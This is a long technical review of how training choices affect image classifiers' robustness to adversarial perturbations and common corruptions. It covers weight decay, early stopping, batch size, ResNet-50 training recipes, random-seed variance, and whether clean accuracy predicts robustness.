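Later results fit the idea that the network memorises its perturbed training images. Gowal and colleagues varied the number of epochs, counting an epoch as the number of updates needed to cover CIFAR-10 once. They scaled the timing of the learning rate cuts to match and kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set. With CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy rose from 47.3% at 50 epochs to 50.8% at 200, then slipped to 50.2% at 400. With 500,000 extra images, the decline began later, with accuracy peaking at 400 epochs and falling by 1.4 points at 800.

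Averaging the weights also helps. Gowal and colleagues kept a second copy of the weights, θ′, and after each update set

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ.

With τ = 0.999, θ′ averages the weights over roughly the last thousand updates. Testing with θ′ instead of θ raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points without extra data. It also kept accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the choice of stopping point mattered less. Two other groups, led by Tianlong Chen and Dongxian Wu, credited weight averaging and a related method with flattening the adversarial loss. Flattening may explain the benefit, but an average over many checkpoints also resembles an ensemble, which could help on its own.

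Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the recent improvements in robust accuracy. TRADES, a method that balances clean and robust accuracy, had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above the usual result for PGD-based training. Rice and colleagues found that the published TRADES code stopped training soon after the first learning rate cut. When they trained for longer, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Ordinary PGD training, when stopped early, reached 57.7% under the attack used in the TRADES paper. However, TRADES and PGD training had also used different weight decays.

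### Weight decay can reverse a comparison

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* lists the settings behind 21 earlier methods for CIFAR-10. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. To see how much this mattered, its authors trained the same Wide ResNet at all three values and kept the best checkpoint each time:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
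|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

Going from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points under AutoAttack and left clean accuracy unchanged.

The paper's results for TRADES, with the same network and the same handling of batch normalisation, show how this confuses comparisons:

| Weight decay | PGD training, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack |
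|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% |

TRADES is ahead by about two points in each row. But the original TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for PGD training. With those settings, PGD training is ahead by 1.3 points. Gowal and colleagues used early stopping and a weight decay of 0.0005 for both methods, and also found TRADES ahead, by 1.1 points. Early stopping therefore explains much of the apparent progress, but not all.

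Part of the benefit of stronger weight decay probably comes from slower overfitting. Networks with less weight decay learned faster at first, but their robust accuracy began to fall earlier. But cutting the learning rate before overfitting began did not remove the advantage of a weight decay of 0.0005, so overfitting cannot be the whole explanation. Slices through the input space also showed a larger region of correct predictions around the pictures at 0.0005. In two faster forms of adversarial training, which ran for 15 and 24 epochs, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added just 1.1 and 1.4 points.

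Gowal and colleagues tested weight decay values from zero to 0.005 and found 0.0005 best both with and without extra data, so more weight decay does not always help. Without extra data, removing weight decay lowered the score by 5.1 points.

The choice of optimiser has a similar effect as in standard training. Under AutoAttack, a ResNet-18 trained with SGD and momentum was 48.5% accurate, compared with 44.0% for Adam and 42.4% for AdamW. However, both adaptive methods were run with a single initial learning rate of 0.0001. Label smoothing added up to 0.8 percentage points under AutoAttack in these experiments, but Gowal and colleagues found no consistent benefit.

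### Adaptive weight decay and the number of epochs

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, argue that no fixed weight decay suits the whole of adversarial training. A small value lets the network overfit late in training, while a large one prevents it from fitting the data at all. They therefore recompute weight decay at every update:

λₜ = κ‖g‖ / ‖w‖,

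where g is the gradient of the loss, w is the weights and κ is a constant (they also smooth λₜ slightly over time). The pull towards zero then has length κ‖g‖. With κ = 0.022, it is always about 2.2% as long as the step that comes from the loss.

On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.2% with the best fixed value to 50.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.1%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 22.5% to 27.2%. Ghiasi and colleagues also varied the length of training on CIFAR-10, choosing the best fixed weight decay again for each length but leaving κ unchanged:

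| Epochs | Best fixed weight decay | Adaptive weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.0% | 49.5% |
| 100 | 46.6% | 51.2% |
| 200 | 45.7% | 50.0% |
| 300 | 44.5% | 48.8% |

With fixed weight decay, robust accuracy fell each time training was lengthened, even with the best checkpoint chosen on a validation set. With adaptive weight decay, robust accuracy varied less and peaked at 100 epochs. The advantage of adaptive weight decay was only 1.5 points at 50 epochs, so most of its gain at 200 epochs came from avoiding a drop in accuracy that shorter training would also have reduced.

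Ghiasi and colleagues' fixed-decay results also look low. Gowal and colleagues reached 50.8% in 200 epochs with the same architecture, a fixed weight decay of 0.0005 and sudden learning rate cuts. Adaptive weight decay reached 50.0% in the same number of epochs. Gowal and colleagues' result dropped to 47.5% when they switched to a cosine schedule, which Ghiasi and colleagues used throughout. The schedule may not explain the whole difference, because Ghiasi and colleagues also trained on 10% fewer images and with a weaker attack. But adaptive weight decay may partly be compensating for a schedule that works poorly for adversarial training.

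It is also unclear whether smaller weights cause the improvement. On CIFAR-10, the norm of the weights was 7.1 with adaptive weight decay and 35.6 with the fixed value. If layers followed by batch normalisation account for most of this difference, their effective learning rate, η/‖w‖², was about 25 times as high with adaptive weight decay at the same nominal rate.

### Batch size on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

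Gowal and colleagues improved robustness on CIFAR-10 by raising the batch size, whereas Xie and Yuille improved it on ImageNet by lowering it:

| Batch size | Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Gowal and colleagues, with extra pictures | Xie and Yuille, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50.8% | 56.7% | |
| 256 | 50.7% | 57.6% | |
| 512 | 51.7% | 57.8% | 42.0% |
| 1,024 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 43.1% |
| 2,048 | | | 43.3% |
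| 4,096 | | | 42.2% |
| 8,192 | | | 41.9% |

Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 on CIFAR-10 added 0.88 points. Reducing it from 4,096 on ImageNet added 1.1 points at 2,048 and 0.9 at 1,024. These results need not conflict, because the first study started below the best batch size for its dataset and the second started above it. Results got worse with batches larger than 512 on CIFAR-10 without extra images, and with batches smaller than 1,024 on ImageNet. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images, so a batch of 2,048 gives more than 600 updates per epoch, while a batch of 512 on CIFAR-10 gives about 98. The best batch size also rose to at least 1,024 when Gowal and colleagues added extra images to CIFAR-10.

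These differences are all small. Gowal and colleagues' robust accuracy varied by ±0.23 points across ten runs at a batch size of 128, so a difference of 0.88 points is probably not due to chance. But there was no gain at batch sizes of 256 or 1,024, so it is hard to call this a trend.

The learning rate can matter far more than the batch size. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, raising the batch size of a Wide ResNet from 128 to 512 at a fixed learning rate of 0.1 lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD from 56.6% to 50.2%. Raising the learning rate in proportion, to 0.4, brought accuracy back up to 55.5%. As in standard training, much of the apparent harm from large batches came from making fewer updates of the same size. Gowal and colleagues' rule gives a learning rate of only 0.2 at a batch size of 512, which may be one reason they found a gain over 128 where *Bag of Tricks* found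 a small loss. Xie and Yuille do not state whether they rescaled the learning rate, so the cause of their ImageNet result is unclear.

### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, looked for a geometric measure that would track robust overfitting. They draw a straight line from a training image to an adversarial example made from it, and measure the gap between the probabilities of the two predicted classes along the line. The boundary thickness is the average length of the part of the line where this gap is between two chosen values, usually 0 and 0.75. A boundary is thick when the network's confidence changes slowly along the line.

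In experiments with adversarial training, a larger initial learning rate, more weight decay, a stronger ℓ1 penalty, cutout and earlier stopping each thickened the boundary and narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. The ordinary margin, which is the smallest distance from any example in the dataset to the boundary, did not distinguish networks that overfitted to different degrees.

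A network can narrow the gap between training and test performance by doing worse on its training images, so a narrower gap does not necessarily mean better robustness. This caution applies to Rice and colleagues' weight decay results, in which even the best setting did not match early stopping when training ran to the end.

Thickness also depends on how confident the network is. For a two-class linear classifier with weights w, thickness between gaps of 0 and 0.75 is

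ln 7 / ‖w‖.

The classifier with w = (3, 4) therefore has a thickness of 0.39. Doubling its weights and offset halves the thickness to 0.19 but does not move the boundary. So a setting that only makes the network less confident can thicken the boundary without making any picture harder to misclassify.

Under standard training on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that mixup gave thicker boundaries than ordinary weight decay, which gave thicker ones than no weight decay. Accuracy on common corruptions followed the same order. Those accuracy gains are real, since measuring them didn't depend on an attack succeeding. But mixup and weight decay both restrain confidence, so the thickness measurements do not show that the boundary moved. Thickness also dropped after each learning rate cut. In adversarial training, robust overfitting begins after such a cut, which fits their account, though the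 cut also lets the network fit its training images more closely.

### How much comes from data, scale and recipe?

Gowal and colleagues' results allow a rough accounting of one large improvement on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet with 28 layers, CIFAR-10 only | 50.8% | |
| With 500,000 extra pictures | 58.4% | 7.6 |
| With an improved recipe | 62.8% | 4.4 |
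| With a network about seven times as large | 65.9% | 3.1 |

The improved recipe combined TRADES, weight averaging, a smoother activation function and more weight on the extra pictures. Adding data made the largest difference, about half of the total, and the recipe made the second largest. These two effects are not fully separate, because Gowal and colleagues also selected a better set of extra pictures, which added 0.8 points for the largest network. The size of each effect also depends slightly on the order in which the changes are made. Without any extra pictures, the full recipe and the largest network together reached 57.1%, so adding data last would contribute 8.7 points.

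On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille found that adding layers kept improving models trained on perturbed inputs at depths where it barely helped models trained normally. Going from 152 to 638 layers raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 46.7%, with no other change to training.

In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues beat the 2020 record of 65.9%, reaching about 71% under AutoAttack. They used a network of the same size and millions of generated images, so network size cannot explain the gain. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in 2024 by increasing network size, generated data and computation together. Later that year, Sajjad Amini and colleagues raised this to about 75% by altering the activations of an already trained network, and the same method reached roughly 60% on ImageNet at 4/255. Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 since 2020 has therefore come from data and scale. For comparison,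 increasing weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved robustness about as much as Gowal and colleagues' switch to a network seven times as large, and it required no extra computation.

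## Are better-trained versions of the same architecture more or less resistant to small input changes?

Newer, more accurate versions of ResNet-50 withstand small input changes better than the original, although most work on training recipes aims only at clean accuracy. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network from 2015, is the usual test case for this work. The evidence is stronger for common corruptions than for worst-case perturbations, and there are exceptions, because some training changes that raise clean accuracy make a network easier to attack.

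### Old and new recipes for ResNet-50

PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers two sets of trained ResNet-50 weights, v1 and v2. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) gives the training recipes for both. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) introduces three more recipes for the same network: A1 (long), A2 (medium) and A3 (short).

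| Setting | v1 | v2 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 90 | 600 | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Updates, roughly | 450,000 | 750,000 | 375,000 | 188,000 | 63,000 |
| Batch size | 256 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Optimiser | SGD | SGD | LAMB | LAMB | LAMB |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
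| Label smoothing | None | 0.1 | 0.1 | None | None |
| Mixup and CutMix | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random alterations | Crops and flips | Also TrivialAugment, erasing | Also RandAugment | Also RandAugment | Also RandAugment |
| Width of training pictures | 224 | 176 | 224 | 224 | 160 |
| Clean accuracy | 76.1% | 80.9% | 80.4% | 79.8% | 78.1% |

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion. TrivialAugment and RandAugment apply random changes such as rotations or contrast shifts. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so a mixed picture can belong fully to two classes. LAMB is an adaptive optimiser for large batches, and its weight decay values are not comparable with those for SGD. The v2 recipe also averages the weights over time and puts several altered copies of the same picture in a batch.

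PyTorch lists the gain in clean accuracy as it added each change to the v1 recipe. Training for 600 epochs gave the largest gain, 1.8 points, and the other steps gave between 0.1 and 0.5 points each. PyTorch says the 1.8 points are overstated, because longer training would have helped much less without the new learning rate schedule and stronger augmentation. Another 0.2 points came from resizing the test images differently, which doesn't change the network.

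"ResNet-50" can therefore refer to quite different classifiers. PyTorch's documentation now lists v2 as the default trained weights, while older studies used v1 or something close to it.

### Worst-case perturbations

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50 networks using the same test procedure. They attacked each one with 40 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ size of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual size for ImageNet. The table also divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, as Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues do in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares 326 ImageNet networks.

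| Recipe | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | PGD accuracy as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.15% | 18.39% | 24% |
| A3 | 77.55% | 23.32% | 30% |
| A2 | 79.80% | 27.03% | 34% |
| A1 | 80.10% | 27.74% | 35% |
| A1H, a variant of A1 | 80.10% | 36.11% | 45% |
| v2 | 80.34% | 39.90% | 50% |

Five other recent recipes scored between 29.6% and 33.7% under attack, so all ten newer recipes beat the original. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain this, because a second network with ordinary training scored 18.9%, only half a percentage point above the first.

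The gains are large at this size but small compared with those from adversarial training. The v2 network did about as well as one adversarially trained on ℓ2 changes of length 0.03, which scored 40.1%. The best adversarially trained network scored 66.4%. Both the original network and v2 failed on more than half of the test pictures, so if misclassified pictures count as zero, the median ℓ∞ boundary distance is below 0.5/255 for both. At the standard size of 4/255, the difference between them would probably be too small to detect.

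Clean accuracy doesn't explain the ranking among the new recipes. A1 and A1H have the same clean accuracy, but their accuracy under attack differs by more than eight points. v2 beats A1 by only 0.2 points in clean accuracy but by 12 points under attack. v2 uses SGD and A1 uses an adaptive optimiser, and Ma and colleagues found that SGD leaves the decision boundary further from the inputs. However, the two recipes also differ in loss, augmentation, picture size and weight averaging.

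### Could the attack have misled?

The attack uses an unusually large step size of 2/255, four times the permitted change, so each step pushes every pixel with a usable gradient to the edge of its permitted range. The attack can move between corners of the permitted region but can't search its interior. In a region this small, a network may be close to linear, in which case the worst change is at a corner and the large step size does little to weaken the attack. If the loss curves more strongly, the attack could miss errors, and more often for some training recipes than others.

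Saturated gradients are unlikely to have favoured v2, because its training recipe discourages confident predictions. The forum post *Significant Differences in the Confidence scores across IMAGENET1K_V1 and IMAGENET1K_V2 ResNet50* reports that, on one picture, v1 gave its top class a probability of 99.8% and v2 gave 58.4%. If this picture is typical, saturation would make v1 look more robust than it is, and the comparison would understate v2's advantage.

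Label smoothing and mixup are a more serious concern, because their apparent gains have mostly disappeared under stronger attacks. Label smoothing can't be the whole explanation, since A2 and A3 don't use it and still beat the original network. But all the new recipes in the table use mixup and CutMix.

Hesse and colleagues combine the results of PGD and the one-step fast gradient sign method, and report that AutoAttack leads to very similar conclusions. This is some reassurance about gradient attacks in general, but particular recipes may still be exceptions even when the attacks agree across a large collection of networks. The choice of attack can also reverse a comparison, as in Zimmer and Karame's learning-rate sweep. Running Square Attack on v1 and v2 would be an easy check.

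### Common corruptions

Measuring accuracy on corrupted pictures doesn't depend on a search, so it avoids these problems. Gavrikov and Keuper used ImageNet-C, which has 19 kinds of corruption at five severities, and ImageNet-C̄, which adds ten kinds chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C.

| Recipe | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.1% | 39.7% |
| A3 | 41.0% | 43.2% |
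| A2 | 49.0% | 47.8% |
| A1 | 50.9% | 49.0% |
| v2 | 50.0% | 49.7% |

v2 gained about nine points on ImageNet-C and ten on ImageNet-C̄, compared with about four on clean pictures. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 62% of its clean accuracy, up from 54% for the original, so the higher starting point explains only part of the gain. Training on similar alterations may explain another part. TrivialAugment and RandAugment change contrast and brightness, and so do some of the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

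A3 is an exception because it was 1.4 points more accurate than the original on clean images but no better on ImageNet-C. It was trained with the fewest updates and on the smallest images, but we can't tell from this comparison whether either was the reason.

The ranking on ImageNet-C also differs from the ranking under PGD attack. A1 was slightly better than v2 on ImageNet-C but far worse under PGD. The adversarially trained network scored 66.4% under PGD but only 38.8% on ImageNet-C, less than the original. Hesse and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on a larger version of it. The larger training set made transformers more resistant to corruptions but less resistant to attacks.

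These benchmark scores average over all severities, so they don't show how gradually each network fails.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

Some older results come closer to isolating the effects of individual training choices. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested about 200 ImageNet networks, including many ResNet-50s, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They report average accuracy over a set of corruptions and average accuracy over PGD attacks at two sizes in each norm. They caution that the PGD average no longer measures the worst case.

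| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy | Average over corruptions | Average over PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, four networks | 75.7–76.1% | 41.6–42.1% | 21.2–21.9% |
| With cutout | 77.1% | 43.8% | 19.8% |
| With mixup | 77.5% | 48.2% | 22.0% |
| With CutMix | 78.6% | 44.7% | 26.5% |
| With Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 45.6% | 43.9% |
| With JPEG compression | 73.6% | 41.8% | 38.3% |
| With motion blur | 67.5% | 38.7% | about 15% |

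Mixup helped mostly against corruptions and CutMix mostly against attacks, while cutout slightly increased vulnerability to attacks. The networks trained with these three methods come from the same code collection, so they can be compared fairly directly. The ordinary networks come from a different source and may have trained for a different number of epochs.

Training on Gaussian noise doubled accuracy under attack, although clean accuracy fell by about three points. This fits the half-space formula. Training on motion blur lowered all three measures. A network that loses clean accuracy can therefore become either easier or harder to attack, depending on what it trained on.

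The most consistent evidence against a general rule comes from EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks in several sizes. Taori and colleagues tested six sizes with and without AutoAugment, a set of picture alterations that an automatic search selected for accuracy. These are the changes in percentage points with AutoAugment:

| EfficientNet size | Clean accuracy | Average over corruptions | Average over PGD attacks |
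|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | +0.37 | +1.43 | −0.39 |
| B1 | +0.81 | +4.12 | −0.64 |
| B2 | +0.89 | +3.45 | −2.95 |
| B3 | +0.84 | +2.19 | −2.46 |
| B4 | +0.32 | +2.39 | −2.82 |
| B5 | +0.52 | +2.02 | −2.75 |

In all six sizes, the more accurate version did better on corruptions and worse under attack. The changes under attack for B0 and B1 are no larger than the spread among the four ordinary ResNet-50s, but the changes for the other four sizes are well outside it. If AutoAugment had no effect on attacks, all six sizes would do worse under attack only about 1 time in 64.

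Gavrikov and Keuper's collection also includes networks that differ mainly in training length. One pair used PixMix, which blends training pictures with fractals and other patterns. Going from 90 to 180 epochs raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points, ImageNet-C accuracy by 1.1 and accuracy under PGD by 0.7. Another three networks used MoCo v3, which learns features without labels before a final layer learns the classes:

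| Epochs of feature learning | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | Under PGD | PGD accuracy as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68.9% | 37.8% | 24.6% | 36% |
| 300 | 72.8% | 42.0% | 27.6% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 74.6% | 43.5% | 27.8% | 37% |

Longer training made these networks more accurate on every test, but the share of clean accuracy they kept under attack hardly changed. If the same holds for supervised training, the extra epochs in v2 probably don't explain most of its gain under PGD. They may still help indirectly by allowing stronger augmentation to work.

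### When the less accurate weights transfer better

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compared v1 and v2 weights for 20 architectures. They froze each network, trained a new final layer on its features, and measured accuracy on nine datasets with other classes, such as flowers, cars and aircraft. This experiment measured transfer to unseen classes, not resistance to perturbed inputs.

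The v2 weights were always more accurate on ImageNet, but they transferred better only 37% of the time. For example, ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, scored 82.3% on ImageNet with the v2 weights and 78.3% with v1. On aircraft, it scored 23.2% with v2 and 35.5% with v1.

Chou and colleagues trained five types of network on CIFAR-10, with four learning rates, four values of weight decay, two optimisers and three random seeds. All the networks had more than 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy. Even networks with nearly the same test accuracy differed widely in how well they classified other datasets when given a new final layer. Those that did badly tended to squeeze each class's features into fewer dimensions.

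This squeezing resembles neural collapse. The pattern did not carry over to robustness in a side test on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, where clean accuracy was the best predictor, though not a fully reliable one. The v2 weights can therefore be worse for learning new classes but still better on blurred or noisy pictures of the old ones.

### How much can the random seed change?

Two training runs with identical hyperparameters still produce different networks, because the initial weights and the order of the pictures are random. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. They tested them on clean pictures and on ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity. The last column gives the gap that two single networks would exceed only 5% of the time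 by chance, assuming a normal distribution:

| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds | Gap needed between two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 0.1 | 0.3 points |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 1.9 points |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 2.2 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 6.7 points |

Accuracy on pixelated images varied across random seeds more than 20 times as much as clean accuracy. A researcher who trains only one network per setting can therefore conclude almost nothing about the setting from a five-point gain on pixelated images. Reducing the gap needed to distinguish two settings to below two points would take 12 networks per setting. Clean accuracy doesn't help identify the seeds that happen to do well on corrupted images, because its correlation with accuracy on each corruption was weak and statistically indistinguishable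 from zero.

Large-scale pre-training didn't remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues also took a bigger network pre-trained on 300 million pictures and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. The standard deviation of accuracy across those runs was 0.1 percentage points on clean pictures and 1.9 on pictures with altered contrast.

Averages over many corruptions vary less between seeds than results on single corruptions, since a seed that does well on one corruption doesn't necessarily do well on the others. The four ordinary ResNet-50s in Taori and colleagues' collection differed by about half a point on average corruption accuracy and by less than a point under PGD. The differences between v2 and the original, nine points on ImageNet-C and more than 21 under PGD, are much too large to come from the seed. Many claims about single ingredients rest on smaller differences, which the seed could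 more easily explain.

The same caution applies to clean accuracy. Wightman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the A2 recipe using 100 seeds. Accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The seed that scored highest on the standard ImageNet test images did not score highest on a newer set. PyTorch's list of v2 improvements includes several gains of between 0.1 and 0.2 points, and most figures in the list come from the best of three runs.

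This problem also arises in medical imaging. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds seed variation to a method for estimating the chance that a paper is wrong to claim one model beats another. Even without seed variation, the original method put that chance above 5% in 86% of classification papers.

### Why a bundled recipe can't identify the cause

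Even a large and repeatable difference between v1 and v2 can't be attributed to any single change in the training recipe. PyTorch lists 11 changes, and the first alone combines a new batch size, learning rate and schedule. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) combines a modern recipe with changes to the ResNet-50 architecture. It attributes most of the improvement in robustness to the recipe, especially CutMix and RandAugment, but its best ResNet-50 includes all the changes.

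The ingredients also interact. Wightman and colleagues tested label smoothing and stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training, in each of their three recipes. Adding them changed clean accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Ingredient | A1, 600 epochs | A2, 300 epochs | A3, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | +0.16 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Stochastic depth | +0.44 | +0.06 | −0.49 |

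Each figure comes from a single seed, so the smaller ones may be noise. But stochastic depth clearly helped in the longest recipe and hurt in the shortest, so a researcher who tested it only in short runs would wrongly reject it for long ones. Short runs could be misleading in the same way about which methods improve robustness.

Weight decay is a less obvious example. The v2 recipe has five times v1's learning rate and a fifth of its weight decay, so the product of the two is the same. According to van Laarhoven's analysis, that product largely determines the long-run effective learning rate in a batch-normalised network. PyTorch raised the learning rate first and lowered the weight decay several steps later. Lowering the weight decay added 0.5 points of clean accuracy, but some of that gain may have come from reversing the earlier rise in the effective learning rate rather than from weaker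 regularisation itself.

In a one-factor comparison, researchers would add each ingredient to v1 and remove it from v2, leaving everything else unchanged. If an ingredient moves the boundary outwards in both cases, the gain can be attributed to it, while one that helps only within v2 depends on the others. With 11 changes, this requires 24 recipes, including v1 and v2, or 120 networks at five seeds each. Testing every combination would require 2,048 recipes. For comparison, one run of A1 takes 110 hours on four GPUs.

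Some factors can't be changed alone. Each optimiser needs its own learning rate, so a fair test has to tune the rate for each one, as Ma and colleagues did. A test of training length needs two versions, one that stretches the learning rate schedule over the longer run and one that adds epochs at the final rate. Comparing them separates the effect of more updates from the effect of cutting the rate later.

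For each picture, researchers would need to run several attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and record the smallest change found that flips the class. They would also need to record the severity at which each corruption first changes the class. They should report clean accuracy too, but the training recipes don't need to have equal clean accuracy. Making it equal, for example by stopping the better recipe early, would change the training length as well.

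## Does accuracy on clean data predict robustness?

Clean accuracy is a good guide to how networks handle noisy, blurred or newly collected pictures, at least when their accuracies differ widely, but a poor guide to how they handle worst-case perturbations. People often confuse three claims: that clean accuracy and distance to the decision boundary are logically independent, that they are uncorrelated across real networks, and that improving one worsens the other. These claims need different kinds of evidence. A single example can settle the first, but a correlation depends on which networks a study includes, and an unavoidable trade-off would have to hold for every possible training method.

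### Can one change without the other?

Clean accuracy depends on which side of the boundary each picture lies, not on how far away the boundary is. The tilted and straight classifiers in the discussion of weight decay both classify every example correctly, but the boundary is about 18 times as far from the data in one as in the other. Conversely, no perturbation can change the prediction of a classifier that gives every picture the same label, but with ten equally common classes it is only 10% accurate.

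Clean accuracy and robustness constrain each other, but neither determines the other. A perfectly accurate boundary has to run between the classes, so its distance from the nearer class can't exceed half the gap between them. Robust accuracy also can't exceed clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and this limit alone can create a correlation between them. Suppose three networks are 60%, 75% and 90% accurate, and an attack makes each one misclassify a third of the pictures it had classified correctly. Their robust accuracies are 40%, 50% and 60%, which correlate perfectly with clean accuracy even though the attack succeeds at the same rate on all three. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy removes this effect, so two studies of the same networks can reach different conclusions if only one of them does so.

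### Corruptions: fewer errors, but a similar drop

For common corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, used their ImageNet-C benchmark to test whether years of progress in accuracy had also produced robustness. They measured robustness in two ways. For each kind of corruption,

corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) / (the same sum for AlexNet),

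where AlexNet is an influential network from 2012. The relative corruption error first subtracts each network's clean error from its five error rates, so it measures how much worse the network gets. Averaging each measure over the 15 corruptions gives the final scores.

Suppose AlexNet has a clean error of 40%, and its error rises to 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% as a fog thickens. A newer network's error starts at 20% and rises to 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The errors under fog sum to 350 for AlexNet and 250 for the newer network, so the newer network's corruption error is 250/350, or 71%. But both networks' errors under fog total 150 points above their clean errors, so the newer network's relative corruption error is 100%, which means no improvement over AlexNet on this measure.

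A third measure, the share of clean accuracy that a network keeps in the fog, leads to yet another conclusion. AlexNet averages 30% accuracy in the fog, which is half of its clean accuracy, while the newer network averages 50%, which is 62.5% of its clean accuracy. Whether the newer network is "more robust" therefore depends on whether one compares errors, lost percentage points or the share of accuracy kept.

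The results for real networks resembled this example, up to a point:

| Network | Clean error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% | 58.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% | 56.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% | 52.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% | 46.9% |
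| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% | 43.2% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, corruption error fell by almost a quarter while relative corruption error rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed and that higher clean accuracy explained most of the improvement. Later architectures did better on both measures. DenseNet-121 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but handles corruptions better. Larger versions of the same design improved in robustness by more than their small gains in accuracy would suggest.

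Clean accuracy predicts fairly well how the networks rank on robustness to corruption. Clean error and corruption error have a correlation of 0.93 across the seven architectures with full results, from AlexNet to ResNet-50. The exceptions are among networks of similar accuracy. For example, VGG-19 has a lower clean error than ResNet-18 (27.6% against 30.2%) but a higher corruption error (88.9% against 84.7%).

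The last column comes from a second test, ImageNet-P, which is closer to a gradually growing perturbation. It turns each picture into a sequence of more than 30 frames that slowly tilts, brightens, blurs or otherwise changes. For most kinds of change, the flip rate measures how often the prediction differs between neighbouring frames, as a percentage of AlexNet's rate. When the object's size slowly changed, a ResNet-18's prediction differed in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames.

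The flip rate measures how often the prediction changes, not whether it is right, so higher accuracy doesn't automatically lower it. It fell a great deal from AlexNet to ResNet-50, while the relative corruption error did not. The two tests also gave different results for some networks. Batch normalisation made VGG-19 more robust to corruptions but less stable on the perturbation sequences, and some VGG networks were at least as stable as ResNets.

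### What clean accuracy predicts about new pictures

A drop in percentage points can also mislead when networks start from different accuracies. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues therefore compared each network with others of the same clean accuracy. They first fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on a changed test set from clean accuracy, using only networks with ordinary training. A network's effective robustness is

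ρ = (its accuracy on the changed test set) − (the accuracy that the curve predicts).

If ordinary networks with 80% clean accuracy typically score 68% on the changed set, a network with the same clean accuracy that scores 71% has an effective robustness of three points. An ordinary network that is more accurate on both sets has an effective robustness of zero, because its higher clean accuracy already predicts its higher score on the changed set.

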